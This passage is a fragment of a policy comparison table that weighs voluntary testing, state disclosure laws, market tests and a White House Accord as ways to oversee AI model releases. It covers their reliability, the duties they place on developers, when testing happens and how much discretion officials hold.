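| Voluntary testing | A pass is no more reliable, and developers can skip the test | May decline; may have to wait for a test they want | Tested before release only if the developer agrees | High, because no statute limits officials |
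| State disclosure laws | Companies describe themselves; only Illinois requires an audit | Main duties in California start above $500 million in revenue | A report is due, but release stays lawful | Low; California can sue over documents but not block a model |
| Market tests | Developers can pick flattering scores; too few tests of catastrophic risk | No legal duty, but customers may demand costly certificates | Anyone can test, usually after release | Low, unless officials adopt a test for purchasing |
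| White House Accord | Auditors have no date to finish; no penalty for a breach | Not bound, but customers may prefer signatories | No special rule | High; political appointees oversee promises with no published criteria |
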